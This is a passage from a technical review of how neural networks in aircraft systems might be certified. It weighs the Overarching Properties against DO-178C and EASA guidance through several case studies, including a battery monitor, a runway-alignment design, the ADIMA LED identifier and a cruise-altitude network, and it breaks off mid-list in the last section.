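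The agreement at level D is weaker evidence than it may appear. The task force took its criteria from DO-178C and used similar safety levels, so the two texts are likely to omit much the same items. Both omit these items because a failure at level D has only minor effects, not because a network is easier to understand at that level.

### How many tests would be enough

Testing remains necessary at every level. Most of the Abstraction Layer's criterion on verifying requirements applies at levels A to D, and it calls for tests that completely cover the requirements under normal and abnormal conditions. A few well-chosen tests may be enough for a caution light, but the team needs a statistical calculation to show that a network misses fewer than one runway in a thousand.

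Suppose the network's true miss rate is *p* and the team runs *n* independent tests, each with a visible runway. The probability that the network passes all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the team needs enough tests that a network with a miss rate of *p* would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

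To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most one in a thousand, the team needs 2,995 tests without a miss. A limit of one in a million requires about 3 million. For the one-in-a-thousand limit, raising the confidence to 99% increases the number of tests to 4,603, while deciding in advance to tolerate one miss increases it to about 4,740 at 95% confidence. Testing the limit on false reports requires a separate set of images without runways.

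The tests must be independent, so the team cannot use the easiest method of filming a single approach and counting every image as a test. A camera that records 30 images a second produces 2,995 in about 100 seconds, but consecutive images are nearly identical, so if the network recognises the runway in one, it will probably recognise it in the next. The team might have to count each approach as a single test.

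The test images must also show conditions in the same proportions as real operations. Suppose the network misses half of all runways when the sun is low, but is otherwise perfect. It would pass 2,995 tests that included no low sun, but the result would apply only to flights in those conditions. If an airline met low sun on one approach in twenty, the true miss rate would be one in forty, or 25 times the limit.

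After a miss, the team will want to retrain the network on the image that caused it. That image can then no longer serve as an independent test, so the team needs new data to support its claim about the retrained network.

Neither text specifies what value of *p* to use, what mix of conditions to test or how much confidence to seek. The Overarching Properties require a record of foreseeable operating conditions, but not of how often each occurs, and they don't quantify the confidence needed at each DAL. The Abstraction Layer refers to "the required confidence" without giving a figure.

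One error rate cannot reasonably apply to every product, since an advisory message and an automatic landing system need very different ones. The team might try to derive its figure from the limits for system failures, as Durand and colleagues propose. For level C, where the limit is about one failure in 100,000 flight hours, the same formula would require roughly 300,000 hours without a failure. But those limits were not meant for measuring software, so the team would need the authority's agreement before relying on them.

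### Whether abstraction is a defect

Delseny and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their 2021 white paper for DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme on dependable machine learning. They judged the Overarching Properties "too abstract to constitute an actionable and complete means of compliance". They said the Abstraction Layer would "probably" not be such a means of compliance for machine learning either, and might need additions. They wrote before the task force had finished its first version, but the published text supports their view because it excludes machine learning altogether.

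They still thought the Overarching Properties could be refined into a more specific set for machine learning, and compiled their own list of desirable qualities, including explainability, robustness and data quality. They considered these qualities necessary but not sufficient. The Overarching Properties, by contrast, may be sufficient for approval but are difficult to demonstrate.

Daw and Holloway reject the criticism that the Overarching Properties are too abstract to be practical, and call abstraction "a strategic strength". A general definition can cover technologies that the existing standards do not. They also warn against simply replacing the properties with qualities such as robustness. A highly robust network could still do the wrong thing, so the applicant must specify how much robustness the product needs and explain why the evidence is enough.

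The runway example supports part of this defence. The properties exposed the missing limit on false reports and gave the team a place to address behaviour at night. They would have been just as useful if the team had chosen another kind of program. The Abstraction Layer identified more precisely where the development method failed, but most of the problems it identified would apply to any neural network, whether it worked well or badly.

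The defence does not answer the objection from Delseny and colleagues, because a text can be practical for organising an argument without being a complete means of compliance. Daw and Holloway themselves say that early work should focus on negotiating a means of compliance. The runway team would enter that negotiation with better questions, but it would still have no agreed error rate or test conditions.

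Daw and Holloway's list of case studies shows that engineers can apply such abstract statements to particular systems, but it is weaker evidence that the method leads to approval. Five of the studies involve machine learning. One examined a network that monitors an aircraft battery, and the researchers could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because of doubts about how well their data represented real conditions. Daw and Holloway count this as a success for the properties because applying them helped reveal the gap.

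## Overarching Properties tested on a battery-monitoring neural network

The battery study that Daw and Holloway mention was an FAA-funded project at General Electric (GE). The GE team believed it was the first to lay a general foundation for certifying machine learning through the Overarching Properties. *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) describes the first phase, in which the team designed a monitor for a backup battery, trained two neural networks for it and worked out what an applicant would have to show.

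### The device and its hazards

The Recorder Independent Power Supply (RIPS) is a backup battery for the flight data recorder. If the aircraft's supply to the recorder falls below 18 volts, the RIPS must provide power for ten minutes, plus or minus one, so that recording continues during an emergency. GE added a battery health monitor to save money by avoiding unnecessary recharging and replacement.

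The monitor orders a recharge when the state of charge, a measure of how full the battery is, falls to 30%. It signals that the battery needs replacing when the state of health falls below 70%. The state of health is the charge a full battery can hold now, as a percentage of what it could hold when new. Separate networks estimate the two quantities. The requirements allow a tolerance of three percentage points on the recharge threshold and one on the replacement threshold.

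For the functional hazard assessment, the team considered a loss of function and an undetected malfunction in every phase of flight. They found two failure conditions. The RIPS might provide no power when the recorder needs it, or it might provide power when it should not. Either could stop the recorder from working but would affect nothing else on the aircraft. The FAA's technical standard order for this type of equipment classifies both as minor, so the team assigned DAL D.

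They then traced how the monitor could contribute to these failures. If it overestimates the battery's charge or health, or stops producing estimates, the battery might not be recharged or replaced in time. The backup battery could then be flat when the aircraft loses its main power.

Paul and colleagues deliberately chose an application whose failure would have mild consequences. They compared the battery monitor with four alternatives, including collision avoidance and object recognition in camera images, and scored it the least complex. They wanted a network simple enough for formal analysis and planned to attempt harder cases later. Success with the battery monitor would therefore be weak evidence that the method works for a landing system, but any difficulty with the monitor would probably be worse with a landing system.

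### Four batteries and two networks

The team trained both networks on a public NASA dataset of lithium-ion batteries, which they chose partly because they trusted its source. In NASA's laboratory, researchers charged each battery at 1.5 amperes until it reached 4.2 volts, then held that voltage until the current fell to 20 milliamperes. They discharged it at 2 amperes down to a cut-off between 2.2 and 2.7 volts. To age the batteries faster, they set some of these cut-offs lower than the manufacturer recommended. They repeated the cycle until each battery's capacity had fallen by about 30%, from its rated 2 ampere-hours to 1.4.

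| | State-of-health network | State-of-charge network |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Seven: voltage and current at the battery and at the load, temperature, time within the cycle, and cycle number | Five: the same without time and cycle number, each sampled at five moments, making 25 values |
| Correct answer used in training | Present capacity divided by rated capacity when new | Charge remaining, calculated by adding up the current over time, divided by capacity at the start of the cycle |
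| Batteries used for training | Three | One |
| Other batteries used for testing | One | Three |

Paul and colleagues plot the estimated and true values but give no numbers for the error, so it is hard to judge whether the state-of-health network stays within its tolerance of one percentage point.

The team also built an automated process that converts the trained networks into C code and tests the whole monitor. They ran preliminary trials on a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer. This work helps address possible differences between the trained and installed models, but it can't show that the training data were suitable.

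### Turning machine-learning risks into premises

The team applied the Overarching Properties only to the two components that contain networks, and used DO-178C and the other existing standards for the rest of the system. Each of these components consists of a network and an input conditioner, ordinary code that keeps abnormal inputs from reaching the network. The team also separated the development data, which engineers use to train and adjust a network, from the qualification data, which they use to judge the finished component.

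Besides networks' trouble with unfamiliar inputs and slight disturbances, two other risks influenced the argument. A network may be inaccurate in the gaps between its training examples. Someone could also plant corrupted examples in the training data, causing a fault that qualification tests might not reveal.

The table summarises the premises for each property and the evidence that the team proposed for the state-of-charge network at level D.

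| Property | Premise | Proposed evidence at level D |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements address all the stakeholders' constraints | Review of the requirements |
| | There is a way to verify the requirements | Review of the qualification plan |
| | The development data contain no malicious inputs | None, because the team dropped this premise |
| | The component has a way to deal with abnormal inputs | Review of the requirements and design |
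| Correctness | Developers trained the network on the intended data | None, because the team dropped this premise |
| | The qualification data represent the foreseeable operating conditions | Review of the data |
| | The component satisfies its requirements | Test results, using the qualification data where needed |
| | The component handles abnormal inputs correctly | Robustness tests |
| Innocuity | The safety assessment identifies every failure mode that could have an unacceptable impact | Review of the assessment |
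| | The requirements mitigate all those failure modes | Review of the requirements |

The first phase ended with these proposals, and the team's diagrams mark the premises as still lacking evidence.

Paul and colleagues dropped two premises by analogy with DO-178C. They regard development data as roughly equivalent to low-level requirements, which DO-178C does not require anyone to review at level D. This is a simple way to adjust an argument to the DAL, but it relies on the standard that the Overarching Properties were meant to provide an alternative to. Paul and colleagues identify this reliance as something to improve.

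The analogy is also weak because programmers in a conventional level D program still work from reviewed high-level requirements. A network gets its behaviour from the development data, so dropping the review of those data leaves the most influential part of the design unexamined. Any problem then has to be found using the qualification data.

### Why the team could not fully show Intent and Correctness

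The 2023 publication has "Final report" on its cover but describes only the first phase. A final report on the second phase followed, along with a 2024 conference paper, *Assurance of AI/ML-Based Aerospace Systems Using Overarching Properties*. Daw and Holloway cite both for the outcome. They date the second-phase report to February 2023, which is probably a mistake because the first-phase report appeared in September 2023.

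The phases also covered different networks. In the first, the team worked through the argument for the state-of-charge network but supplied no evidence. The outcome Daw and Holloway report is for the state-of-health network. They report that doubts about the data prevented the team from fully demonstrating Intent and Correctness, but that the team did establish Innocuity. They give no test results or error figures.

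The training data fell far short of the requirements from the first phase. The team required data that covered states of health from 0% to 100%, with no gap greater than half a percentage point. But NASA's researchers stopped testing each battery at about 70%, the level at which the monitor must start calling for a replacement. The network therefore had many examples of batteries approaching the limit, but few or none of batteries well past it.

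The operating conditions differ too. The monitor must work from −15 to 55 °C, but Paul and colleagues say in one place that the batteries were tested at room temperature and in another that the tests covered different temperatures. Under the requirements, a battery voltage below 17 volts is a sign that maintenance is due, so the aircraft's battery must normally supply far more than the 4.2 volts at which NASA's researchers stopped raising the voltage. Engineers would have to convert the measurements and show that a larger battery ages in the same way.

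The NASA batteries aged through rapid, repeated use, whereas a backup battery may sit fully charged for most of its life. Lithium-ion batteries deteriorate when idle as well as when in use. Paul and colleagues assumed that the laboratory discharges were equivalent to those in service, but an assessor would want evidence for this.

These differences matter for Correctness because the qualification data must represent the foreseeable operating conditions. Paul and colleagues had warned that this premise might be impossible to guarantee when the conditions vary continuously, as temperature and current do. They included it anyway because they wanted to identify sufficient premises, even if applicants would struggle to support them.

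Intent concerns the requirements, so it is less obvious why unrepresentative data would affect it. In the level D argument of 2023, the team had dropped the only Intent premise about the development data. But in the same group's later study, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, the argument for Intent also covers whether the development data suit the operating conditions, because the group reasons that what a network learns from its data takes the place of low-level requirements. If the team had already adopted this view in the second phase, poor data would have counted against both properties.

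The 2023 requirements also contain more ordinary mistakes that a review for Intent should catch. Under the requirement for the "No Fault" signal, the device switches on the "RIPS Active" signal instead. The recharging threshold is 30% in the main list but 35% in a machine-readable version.

The meaning of 30% is also unclear. Paul and colleagues describe the threshold in one place as a share of the battery's nominal capacity, but elsewhere define the state of charge relative to what the battery could hold at the start of the cycle. For a battery at 70% health, the second definition would allow the charge to fall to 21% of nominal capacity before a recharge. Someone would have to show that this is enough to run the recorder for ten minutes. These mistakes have nothing to do with machine learning and are much easier to correct than a shortage of suitable data.

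### How the team established Innocuity

Paul and colleagues avoid having to sort a network's weights into necessary and surplus parts by using something like a proof by contradiction:

1. The safety assessment identifies every way in which the component could cause an unacceptable impact.
2. The requirements mitigate all of them.
3. The component satisfies its requirements, which is what Correctness establishes.
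4. Therefore no part of the component, required or not, can have an unacceptable impact.

They call this an ad hoc solution, needed until someone finds a principled way to identify the parts of a network.

Several features of the system make the first two steps manageable. A failure can affect only the flight recorder, and the assessment found just two failure conditions. The networks' estimates lead to only two actions, a recharge and a call for maintenance, so engineers can list the harmful mistakes fairly easily. Listing them would be much harder for a network that steers an aircraft.

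The monitor also has safeguards that do not depend on either network. It must report a failure if the temperature, voltage or current is outside its permitted range, and call for maintenance whenever the battery's voltage falls below 17 volts, whatever state of health the network estimates. Paul and colleagues say that working on Innocuity led them to pay more attention to the component's own failure modes and write more derived requirements than usual at level D. This seems to be a benefit of the method, because the extra requirements can improve the design even if the argument is never finished.

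But the safeguards have gaps. Paul and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on a network when its inputs were outside the training data, but the permitted ranges are much wider than the conditions in NASA's tests. For example, the monitor accepts voltages up to 40 volts. Checking each measurement separately also can't detect an unusual combination of individually normal values. The 17-volt check may miss a worn battery, which can show a normal voltage until it has to deliver power for several minutes.

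In the 2023 argument, Innocuity depends on Correctness, yet Daw and Holloway report that the team established Innocuity without fully demonstrating Correctness. They do not explain how. Perhaps the team counted Innocuity as established once reviewers had accepted the first two steps, which concern only the safety assessment and the requirements. In that case, the team showed only that the monitor would be harmless if it satisfied its requirements, not that the actual monitor is harmless.

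The checks in the 2023 requirements do not seem sufficient to support a stronger reading, that the conventional safeguards make the device acceptable even when a network is wrong. If the network overestimated a battery's health while all the measurements remained within their ranges, the monitor might never indicate that the battery needed replacing. In its later runway study, the group concluded that a component's own requirements cannot control every wrong answer to an unfamiliar input, and allowed other parts of the system to provide the protection.

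### Finding the gap and closing it

Daw and Holloway think the outcome shows the "diagnostic power" of the Overarching Properties, and a comparison with DO-178C partly supports them. A developer who followed Dmitriev and colleagues' approach to that standard would still have to verify the data set, but could accept the trained network as given and check mainly that the code matched it. The Correctness property, however, refers explicitly to foreseeable operating conditions, so the GE team had to ask whether its four batteries were typical of those in service.

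But even without the properties, anyone who compared the required range of training data with NASA's description of its tests would have seen that the data stopped at 70%. Paul and colleagues say that machine-learning engineers already know the danger of using a network outside its training data. The properties mainly helped by connecting this familiar problem to the approval decision, so that an applicant could not report good test results without addressing it.

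The properties did not specify how much data the team would need, but the formula for testing the runway detector gives a rough idea. If the authority wanted 95% confidence that the network would judge at least 95% of batteries within the tolerance, the team would need to test 59 batteries without a failure, or 299 if the target were 99% of batteries. The team kept aside one battery for testing the state-of-health network, and a success on it would rule out only a failure rate above 95%. Thousands of measurements from that battery would not change this, because they show little about how other batteries age.

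Even these numbers hold only if the team picks its batteries at random from those in service. Testing another 59 in NASA's laboratory under the same conditions would not fill the gaps in temperature, age and use. Somebody would also have to decide whether 95% was good enough for a flight recorder's backup supply. In the 2023 argument, that decision falls to a reviewer, who must judge whether the data "adequately" represent the operating conditions.

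## Overarching Properties tested on detection, landing and collision-avoidance systems

For the next phase of the project, the GE team wanted a system whose failure could destroy an aircraft, whereas a fault in the battery monitor would at worst stop a flight recorder. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* describes the resulting design, in which neural networks help to steer an aircraft along the runway after touchdown.

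The team scored four candidates on nine criteria. They gave the most weight to criteria such as the complexity of the AI, the FAA's commercial interest and whether a working network already existed. They gave little weight to the severity of failure and none to the maturity of the verification evidence. The runway system, which is hypothetical and not proposed for installation, scored highest. The team assumed DAL A for it so that they could test their arguments rigorously.

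### Steering by camera

Such a system might land an aircraft whose pilots were incapacitated, as those of Helios Airways Flight 522 were in 2005. The design has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera sends images to its own perception unit, which contains an input filter and a trained network. The filter blocks images that differ too much from the training data. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and its angle to that line. The flight management system compares the three sets of estimates, determines a correction and sends it to the autopilot.

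The team considered one version in which a pilot can override the autopilot and another with no human supervision. They judged that a failure could be catastrophic in either version.

The network and its data came from earlier public research. A flight simulator produced the images, using a Cessna 208B that moved along one runway at Grant County International Airport. A simulated camera on the right wing recorded one image a second in morning, afternoon, overcast and night conditions. The network's creators cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, shrank each image and divided it into 128 squares. They averaged the 16 brightest pixels in each square, which left an image of 8 by 16 values.

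The network passes those 128 values through layers of 16, 8 and 8 nodes to its two outputs. It has about 2,300 weights and biases, which is very few for a network that interprets images. Its creators kept it simple so that they could analyse it with Marabou, a tool for proving properties of neural networks. The GE team report no proofs of their own.

The creators trained one network on each of the four conditions and a fifth on all of them. The table gives each network's error on test images, measured by a loss that combines the squared errors of the two outputs. Lower numbers are better.

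| Training images | Tested in the morning | Tested in the afternoon | Tested under overcast | Tested at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

A network can perform much worse in conditions missing from its training data. The network trained only on morning data has a loss about 45 times higher at night than in the morning. The team chose the network trained on all four conditions, which performs best at night, but its loss is still four to six times higher at night than by day.

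It is hard to tell from these numbers whether the network is accurate enough. If the loss is the sum of the mean squared errors in metres and degrees, the typical error in position is at most about two metres by day and four at night. But the average can be low even if rare errors are large enough to take an aircraft off the runway, and the team set no limit on errors of either kind.

The test set is also too small for DAL A. The chosen network had 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images. Even if every test image were independent and the network had met some agreed limit on all of them, the formula used earlier for the runway detector would give 95% confidence only that the network fails on fewer than about one image in 8,800. Images taken a second apart on the same runway are far from independent, and none of the images came from a real camera. The networks for the nose and left wing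 would also need images taken from those positions.

### When a wrong answer counts as a failure

The team looked for failure conditions in the whole system, the perception units and a single network. They rated all six of their examples catastrophic.

| Level | Failure condition | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of steering | The aircraft can't land safely |
| | Incorrect steering | The aircraft can't land safely |
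| Perception units | Loss of data | No unit provides an estimate |
| | Misleading data | The combined estimates point to the wrong path |
| Single network | Lack of robustness | Noise or distortion absent from the training data causes a wrong estimate |
| | Unfamiliar inputs | The inputs change, perhaps after a sensor is recalibrated, and the filter blocks them |

Safety engineers usually look for something that has broken or was designed wrongly, but a network may give a wrong answer to an ordinary image because it never trained on a similar one. Nobody expects a network to be right every time, so the team call this behaviour "acceptable" at the network level. They still class any network behaviour that could contribute to a failure at a higher level of the system as a failure condition. This seems right, because otherwise the safety assessment could leave out the errors that matter most.

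The table shows a trade-off in the input filter. Blocking abnormal images protects the flight management system from misleading estimates but also deprives it of data. Fog would affect all three cameras at once, so three filters working as intended could cause a total loss of data, which the team rate as catastrophic. A more lenient filter would let more wrong estimates through. The team leave open how to define an abnormal image precisely enough to design the filter.

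### The revised arguments

As in the battery study, the team applied the properties only to the component that contains the network and left the rest of the system to existing standards. The table summarizes the premises for each property and compares them with what the team supplied.

| Property | What an applicant must show | What the study supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements are correct, complete and verifiable; the development data suit the operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples; the network is not used outside its intended scope | Example requirements and a simulated data set | Limits on error, a test of whether the data are representative, and a definition of abnormal images |
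| Correctness | The training process and qualification data are suitable, and both the trained network and its installed version meet the requirements | Losses for the trained network | Separate qualification data, a pass mark, and tests on suitable hardware |
| Innocuity | The safety assessment identifies every failure condition of the component, and requirements on the component or on later parts of the system deal with all of them | Six failure conditions across the three levels and one requirement for the flight management system | A reason to believe the list is complete, and evidence that the backup works |

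Therefore, none of the premises is fully supported. The team wrote them as general conditions for many kinds of network and let applicants choose the evidence. It also encoded the hazards and requirements in a machine-readable form, so that software could help assemble an assurance case once evidence existed.

The example requirements show that Intent would still take a lot of work to satisfy. Under the system requirement, each perception unit must compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway's centreline. The requirement gives no tolerance and omits the distance from the centreline, although the network estimates that too. An aircraft rolling parallel to the centreline but 20 metres to one side would have an angle of zero, yet could be off the runway.

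Another requirement, for robustness, is that the training data include altered images covering all known variations that could affect the network's output, apart from deliberate attacks. This usefully turns a hazard into an instruction for the people who prepare the data, but a reviewer would have to decide which variations are "known" and how many examples of each are enough. The team considered the quality of this requirement outside the scope of their study.

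Working with the public network also led the team to add an assumption about image processing. Shrinking an image to 128 values changes it drastically, so developers must process images in the same way during training, qualification and flight. The team expect somebody to verify this step separately, as part of the equipment that feeds the network. DO-178C could support a claim that the code averages the right pixels, but not that the remaining 128 values contain enough information to find the centreline at night. An applicant would have to cover this question in one of the two arguments.

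### What three cameras can catch

Innocuity required the hardest change. In the battery study, the component's own requirements had to address every failure condition. A perception unit has no information about runways beyond what its network learned from the training data, so it can't detect when its output for an ordinary image is wrong. The team therefore allowed later parts of the system to protect against such errors, and added two more cameras and perception units so that the flight management system could compare the results.

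The team's one requirement for this backup is that the flight management system must announce a failure when all three inputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles. They chose redundancy as a simple illustration and say there are other ways to provide the protection.

The comparison works only if the networks make different mistakes. Suppose each network is wrong on one landing in 1,000. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together on one landing in a billion, which seems low enough for DAL A. But if one error in ten had a cause that affected all three networks in the same way, such as glare from a wet runway, they would all give the same wrong answer on one landing in 10,000, and the flight management system would find no disagreement to announce. Networks with similar designs and training data could easily share such weaknesses.

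The requirement also does not define how long a cycle lasts. If a cycle lasted one second, the interval between the training images, an aircraft rolling at 50 metres a second could travel up to 500 metres before the warning. In the version without a pilot, nobody could respond to the warning, so the system would need another way to steer or stop, which the requirement does not provide.

In the team's argument, an applicant can establish Innocuity by showing that suitable requirements exist for the flight management system. Other engineers then verify separately that the system meets them. This division is practical, but showing Innocuity this way would provide little assurance until the verification was complete.

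### Whether approval at DAL A is within reach

The GE team think their results "show promise", but say they must still answer several challenging questions before they can rigorously validate the arguments. They need ways to test whether a data set represents complex conditions, to detect a network's failures during operation and to estimate how often a network will fail. They also ask whether the arguments could include some explanation of how a network reaches its answers.

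The lack of a known failure rate for the network may be the most serious gap. Engineers know roughly how often a conventional sensor fails, so they can decide how many to install and how to monitor them. Without that figure for the network, they can't tell whether three cameras are enough. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA report published a month earlier, also describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning confidently for uses such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance.

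On this evidence, an applicant could use the GE arguments to plan a DAL A project but would be a long way from completing one.

### A lighting system judged in two ways

Researchers at the University of Stuttgart built a much simpler device and tested it more fully. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) judged it against both the Overarching Properties and EASA's concept paper, which lists objectives for developers of machine-learning systems.

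The device, called ADIMA, identifies what someone has plugged into an avionics computer. Several aircraft systems may share the computer, so a wiring mistake could connect the wrong equipment. The prototype recognises coloured LEDs by measuring how their voltage varies with current. It could control cabin lighting, at DAL D, or emergency lighting, at DAL A. If it mistook a motor for an LED and sent the motor commands, it could start a fire, which the researchers class as catastrophic.

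ADIMA uses two networks. An autoencoder compresses each electrical curve into two values and then reconstructs the curve from them. It has learned to do this for ordinary LEDs, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar device. If the reconstruction is good, a second network, the classifier, predicts the LED's colour.

The researchers measured 20 LEDs in each of four colours, 20 times per LED. The classifier made no errors on the training and validation data. It misclassified every motor and empty socket, usually with 100% confidence. In the complete system, the autoencoder caught these cases, so the classifier never had to classify them.

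Worn LEDs were harder to identify. The autoencoder classed 14% of new LEDs as aged and 16.5% of aged LEDs as new. Luettig and colleagues accept both results, because manufacturing differences may shorten a new LED's life and an aged LED still works. But the system's requirement for judging an LED's health mentions 5% false positives and less than 1% false negatives, so a reviewer would want to know how the results relate to those limits. The classifier also identified the correct colour for only 83.3% of aged LEDs.

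The most revealing mistake occurred in a further test, which was meant to examine the effect of temperature. The sample also included a different type of green LED that behaved electrically like a blue one. The classifier labelled it blue, and the autoencoder did not flag it as abnormal. Better training could not have prevented this error, because the measurements did not contain the information needed to tell the two apart.

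### What each approach exposed

Luettig and colleagues list 13 objectives in EASA's concept paper that they did not meet. Seven of these do not apply at DAL D. Several others concern written plans and procedures, which the researchers considered outside their project. They also set aside whole groups of objectives on human factors, ethics and explaining the AI's decisions to users, because the flight crew never interacts with ADIMA.

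Applying the concept paper exposed weaknesses in how the team had worked. Some objectives require independent checks at the higher levels, which the small university team could not provide. Different people collected the training data and the main test data, but the person who collected the test data also did the analysis and implementation. The argument based on the Overarching Properties focused on the networks and their data, and did not include this lack of independence as a reason for doubt.

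Luettig and colleagues' argument for DAL A instead exposed doubts about whether the evidence was enough, which they recorded as defeaters.

One set of defeaters concerned the operational design domain. The researchers had listed everything they thought could affect an LED's electrical curve, then tested the effects of temperature and cable length. They could not show that the list was complete or that their data represented every condition on it. They also had no method for identifying all the devices outside the domain that someone might connect. For example, nobody had thought to include the unusual green LED.

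Another defeater concerned verification coverage. The researchers had tested the networks alone and as part of a complete system with seven LEDs, and the complete system passed every test. But they had no measure of how much testing would be sufficient. Studies have found that the number of nodes the tests activate is a poor measure of how much of a network's behaviour they have covered. The argument's stated goal was to identify colours with no more than one error in a million. By the runway detector's formula, demonstrating that error rate would take about three million tests.

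Daw and Holloway say that other approaches had left these difficulties implicit, but this is only partly true of the operational design domain. The concept paper has an explicit objective for developers to confirm that the domain and data sets are appropriate, and Luettig and colleagues reported that they had no reliable way to meet it. A table of objectives lists this problem as one unmet item among thirteen, but in the argument a reviewer can see that it undermines the claim that the developers have specified the right behaviour.

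The claim is stronger for verification coverage. The team could meet many of the concept paper's objectives by running suitable tests and recording the results. But they could not explain why those tests justified believing that ADIMA was correct, which they needed to do to complete the argument.

A single team made the comparison, and Daw has long worked on the Overarching Properties, so another team might have drawn the contrast less sharply. The two approaches seem easy to combine. A developer could use EASA's objectives to organise the work and an argument to explain why the results are good enough.

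ADIMA also does more than the runway design to prevent shared mistakes. For emergency lighting, Luettig and colleagues propose different types of hardware and separately trained networks, some using fixed currents and others fixed voltages. This should make identical errors less likely. But both methods measure the same relationship between current and voltage, so the unusual green LED might well cause errors in both. Luettig and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved networks can be made sufficiently independent.

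### Arguments for three more systems

In *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification*, Späth, Varchev and colleagues (2025) compared arguments for three publicly available applications. They wanted to see how an authority might use such arguments to compare methods and identify good practice before a standard exists. The arguments shared some elements, but the strategy depended heavily on the technology and its use.

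The landing aid uses camera images to guide an aircraft to the runway. According to Daw and Holloway, who worked on the study, the study's argument focuses on the quality of the training data, measures of performance and ways to detect unfamiliar images. These concerns are much the same as in the GE study, so an applicant would again need to show that the collected images represent what the camera will capture in service.

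The collision-avoidance network imitates a table that engineers have already validated. The table lists what the aircraft should do in each situation, such as turn left or continue on its course. It takes up a lot of memory, so a network that gives nearly the same answers in less space would be useful. Späth and colleagues' argument relies on both mathematical proof and a safety net that corrects the network during flight.

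The third system monitors the health of an aircraft engine. It uses a digital twin (a computer model of the engine) and a network that takes account of known physics. Its developers also use transfer learning, in which a network trained for one task becomes the starting point for another. The argument must connect evidence about this reuse and the network's behaviour to the safety goals of the whole system.

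### Why a reference table helps

The collision-avoidance network is the easiest of the three to argue for, because its developers can use the table to answer many questions that the other developers have to work out for themselves.

Under Intent, the table, which other engineers have already checked, can serve as the record of what the network should do. Nobody has a comparable table for camera images. Even if each of the 128 values in GE's pictures had only 256 levels, there would be about 10³⁰⁸ possible pictures. Most would be meaningless, but nobody could list the ones that show a runway and write the correct answer beside each.

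For Correctness, the developers can run the network on every entry in the table and count the disagreements. Because they test every entry, they don't have to ask whether a sample is representative. If, for example, the table has a million entries and the network gets 1,000 wrong, the developers can store the correct answers to those 1,000 in a much smaller table that the system consults first. This safety net can correct the known errors without restoring the full table.

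GE's simulator also supplied a correct answer for each image, since it recorded exactly where the aircraft was. But those answers cover only the generated images. Even if the simulator generated many more, an applicant would still have to show that they resembled real runways closely enough.

An aircraft will also meet situations that fall between the table's entries, and mathematical proof can help with these. The inputs to a collision-avoidance network are a few quantities with clear meanings, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. *UR4NNV* (2024) lists ten rules for networks of this kind. One is that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network should advise a strong right turn. Engineers can express "near" and "from the left" as ranges of numbers, then use a verification tool to prove that the network gives that advice throughout those ranges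 or to find a case where it does not.

Proof is less useful for a network that interprets images, because no simple range of pixel values defines "a wet runway at dusk". A tool might prove that slight changes to a particular image cannot alter the network's answer much, but it could not prove that the answer is right for every image of a runway.

The table also makes Innocuity easier to discuss. If the network advises a turn where the table advises none, the developers have found an unwanted behaviour without searching the weights for it. In an image network, a harmful behaviour may go unnoticed until someone happens to test a scene that triggers it.

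The engine monitor falls between the other two. Its developers can compare the network's answers with the digital twin and with known physical laws, much as the drone researchers compared their onboard program with a trusted ground model. But the twin is only a model, and a real engine may wear in ways it does not represent. Transfer learning adds the premise that what the network learned in one setting still holds in the other. Luettig and colleagues warn that transfer learning can make performance worse and that it is hard to measure how well it works.

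A neural network that perfectly copied a collision-avoidance table would still repeat any mistake in the table, and would give bad advice if the sensors misjudged the other aircraft's position. The developers must also define the conditions in which the network may operate, called its operational design domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) does this for PYCASX, a system that uses neural networks to compress collision-avoidance tables. The paper's operational design domain is more detailed than those earlier teams wrote for the same use, although they also had a table to work from.

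## The FAA's approval route for a cruise-altitude neural network

The collision-avoidance network was easier to argue for because its developers had a trusted table to copy. Collins Aerospace chose a similar problem when it took a neural network to the FAA. Its Recommended Cruise Level (RCL) function suggests an aircraft's best cruising altitude, which conventional software can also calculate. The FAA agreed to a means of compliance for the network, which none of the machine-learning trials described so far obtained.

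### A small network in place of a long calculation

An aircraft's most economical altitude usually rises as the aircraft burns fuel and becomes lighter, and it also depends on wind and temperature. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, describe the conventional algorithm for calculating this altitude as computationally intensive. Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* (Kirov, 2026), also from Collins, lists savings in computing resources among the reasons for using machine learning on board.

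In Evans (2025), *Certifying the Future*, Collins engineer Kyle Ford explains that the company started with a modest function because it wanted to test the certification path rather than offer pilots something new.

The choice of function probably made testing easier, because developers can run the conventional algorithm on the ground for any number of simulated flights and compare its answers with the network's. Collins does not appear to have published how it produced its data, but this would be an obvious method.

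Collins and the FAA treated the function as DAL D because it only recommends an altitude, which the pilot can ignore. A poor suggestion would normally waste some fuel. A suggestion to climb higher than a heavy aircraft can safely fly would be more serious, but it could do harm only if the pilot accepted it. The rating therefore depends on pilots being able to recognise a bad suggestion. If the network sent its answer directly to the autopilot, the safety engineers would have to reconsider the level. Level D also avoids much of the difficulty with DO-178C, as Dmitriev and colleagues found.

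### What the FAA accepted

Collins began by sending the FAA a white paper. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it covered three subjects:

- The network's design and intended use, including its operational design domain.
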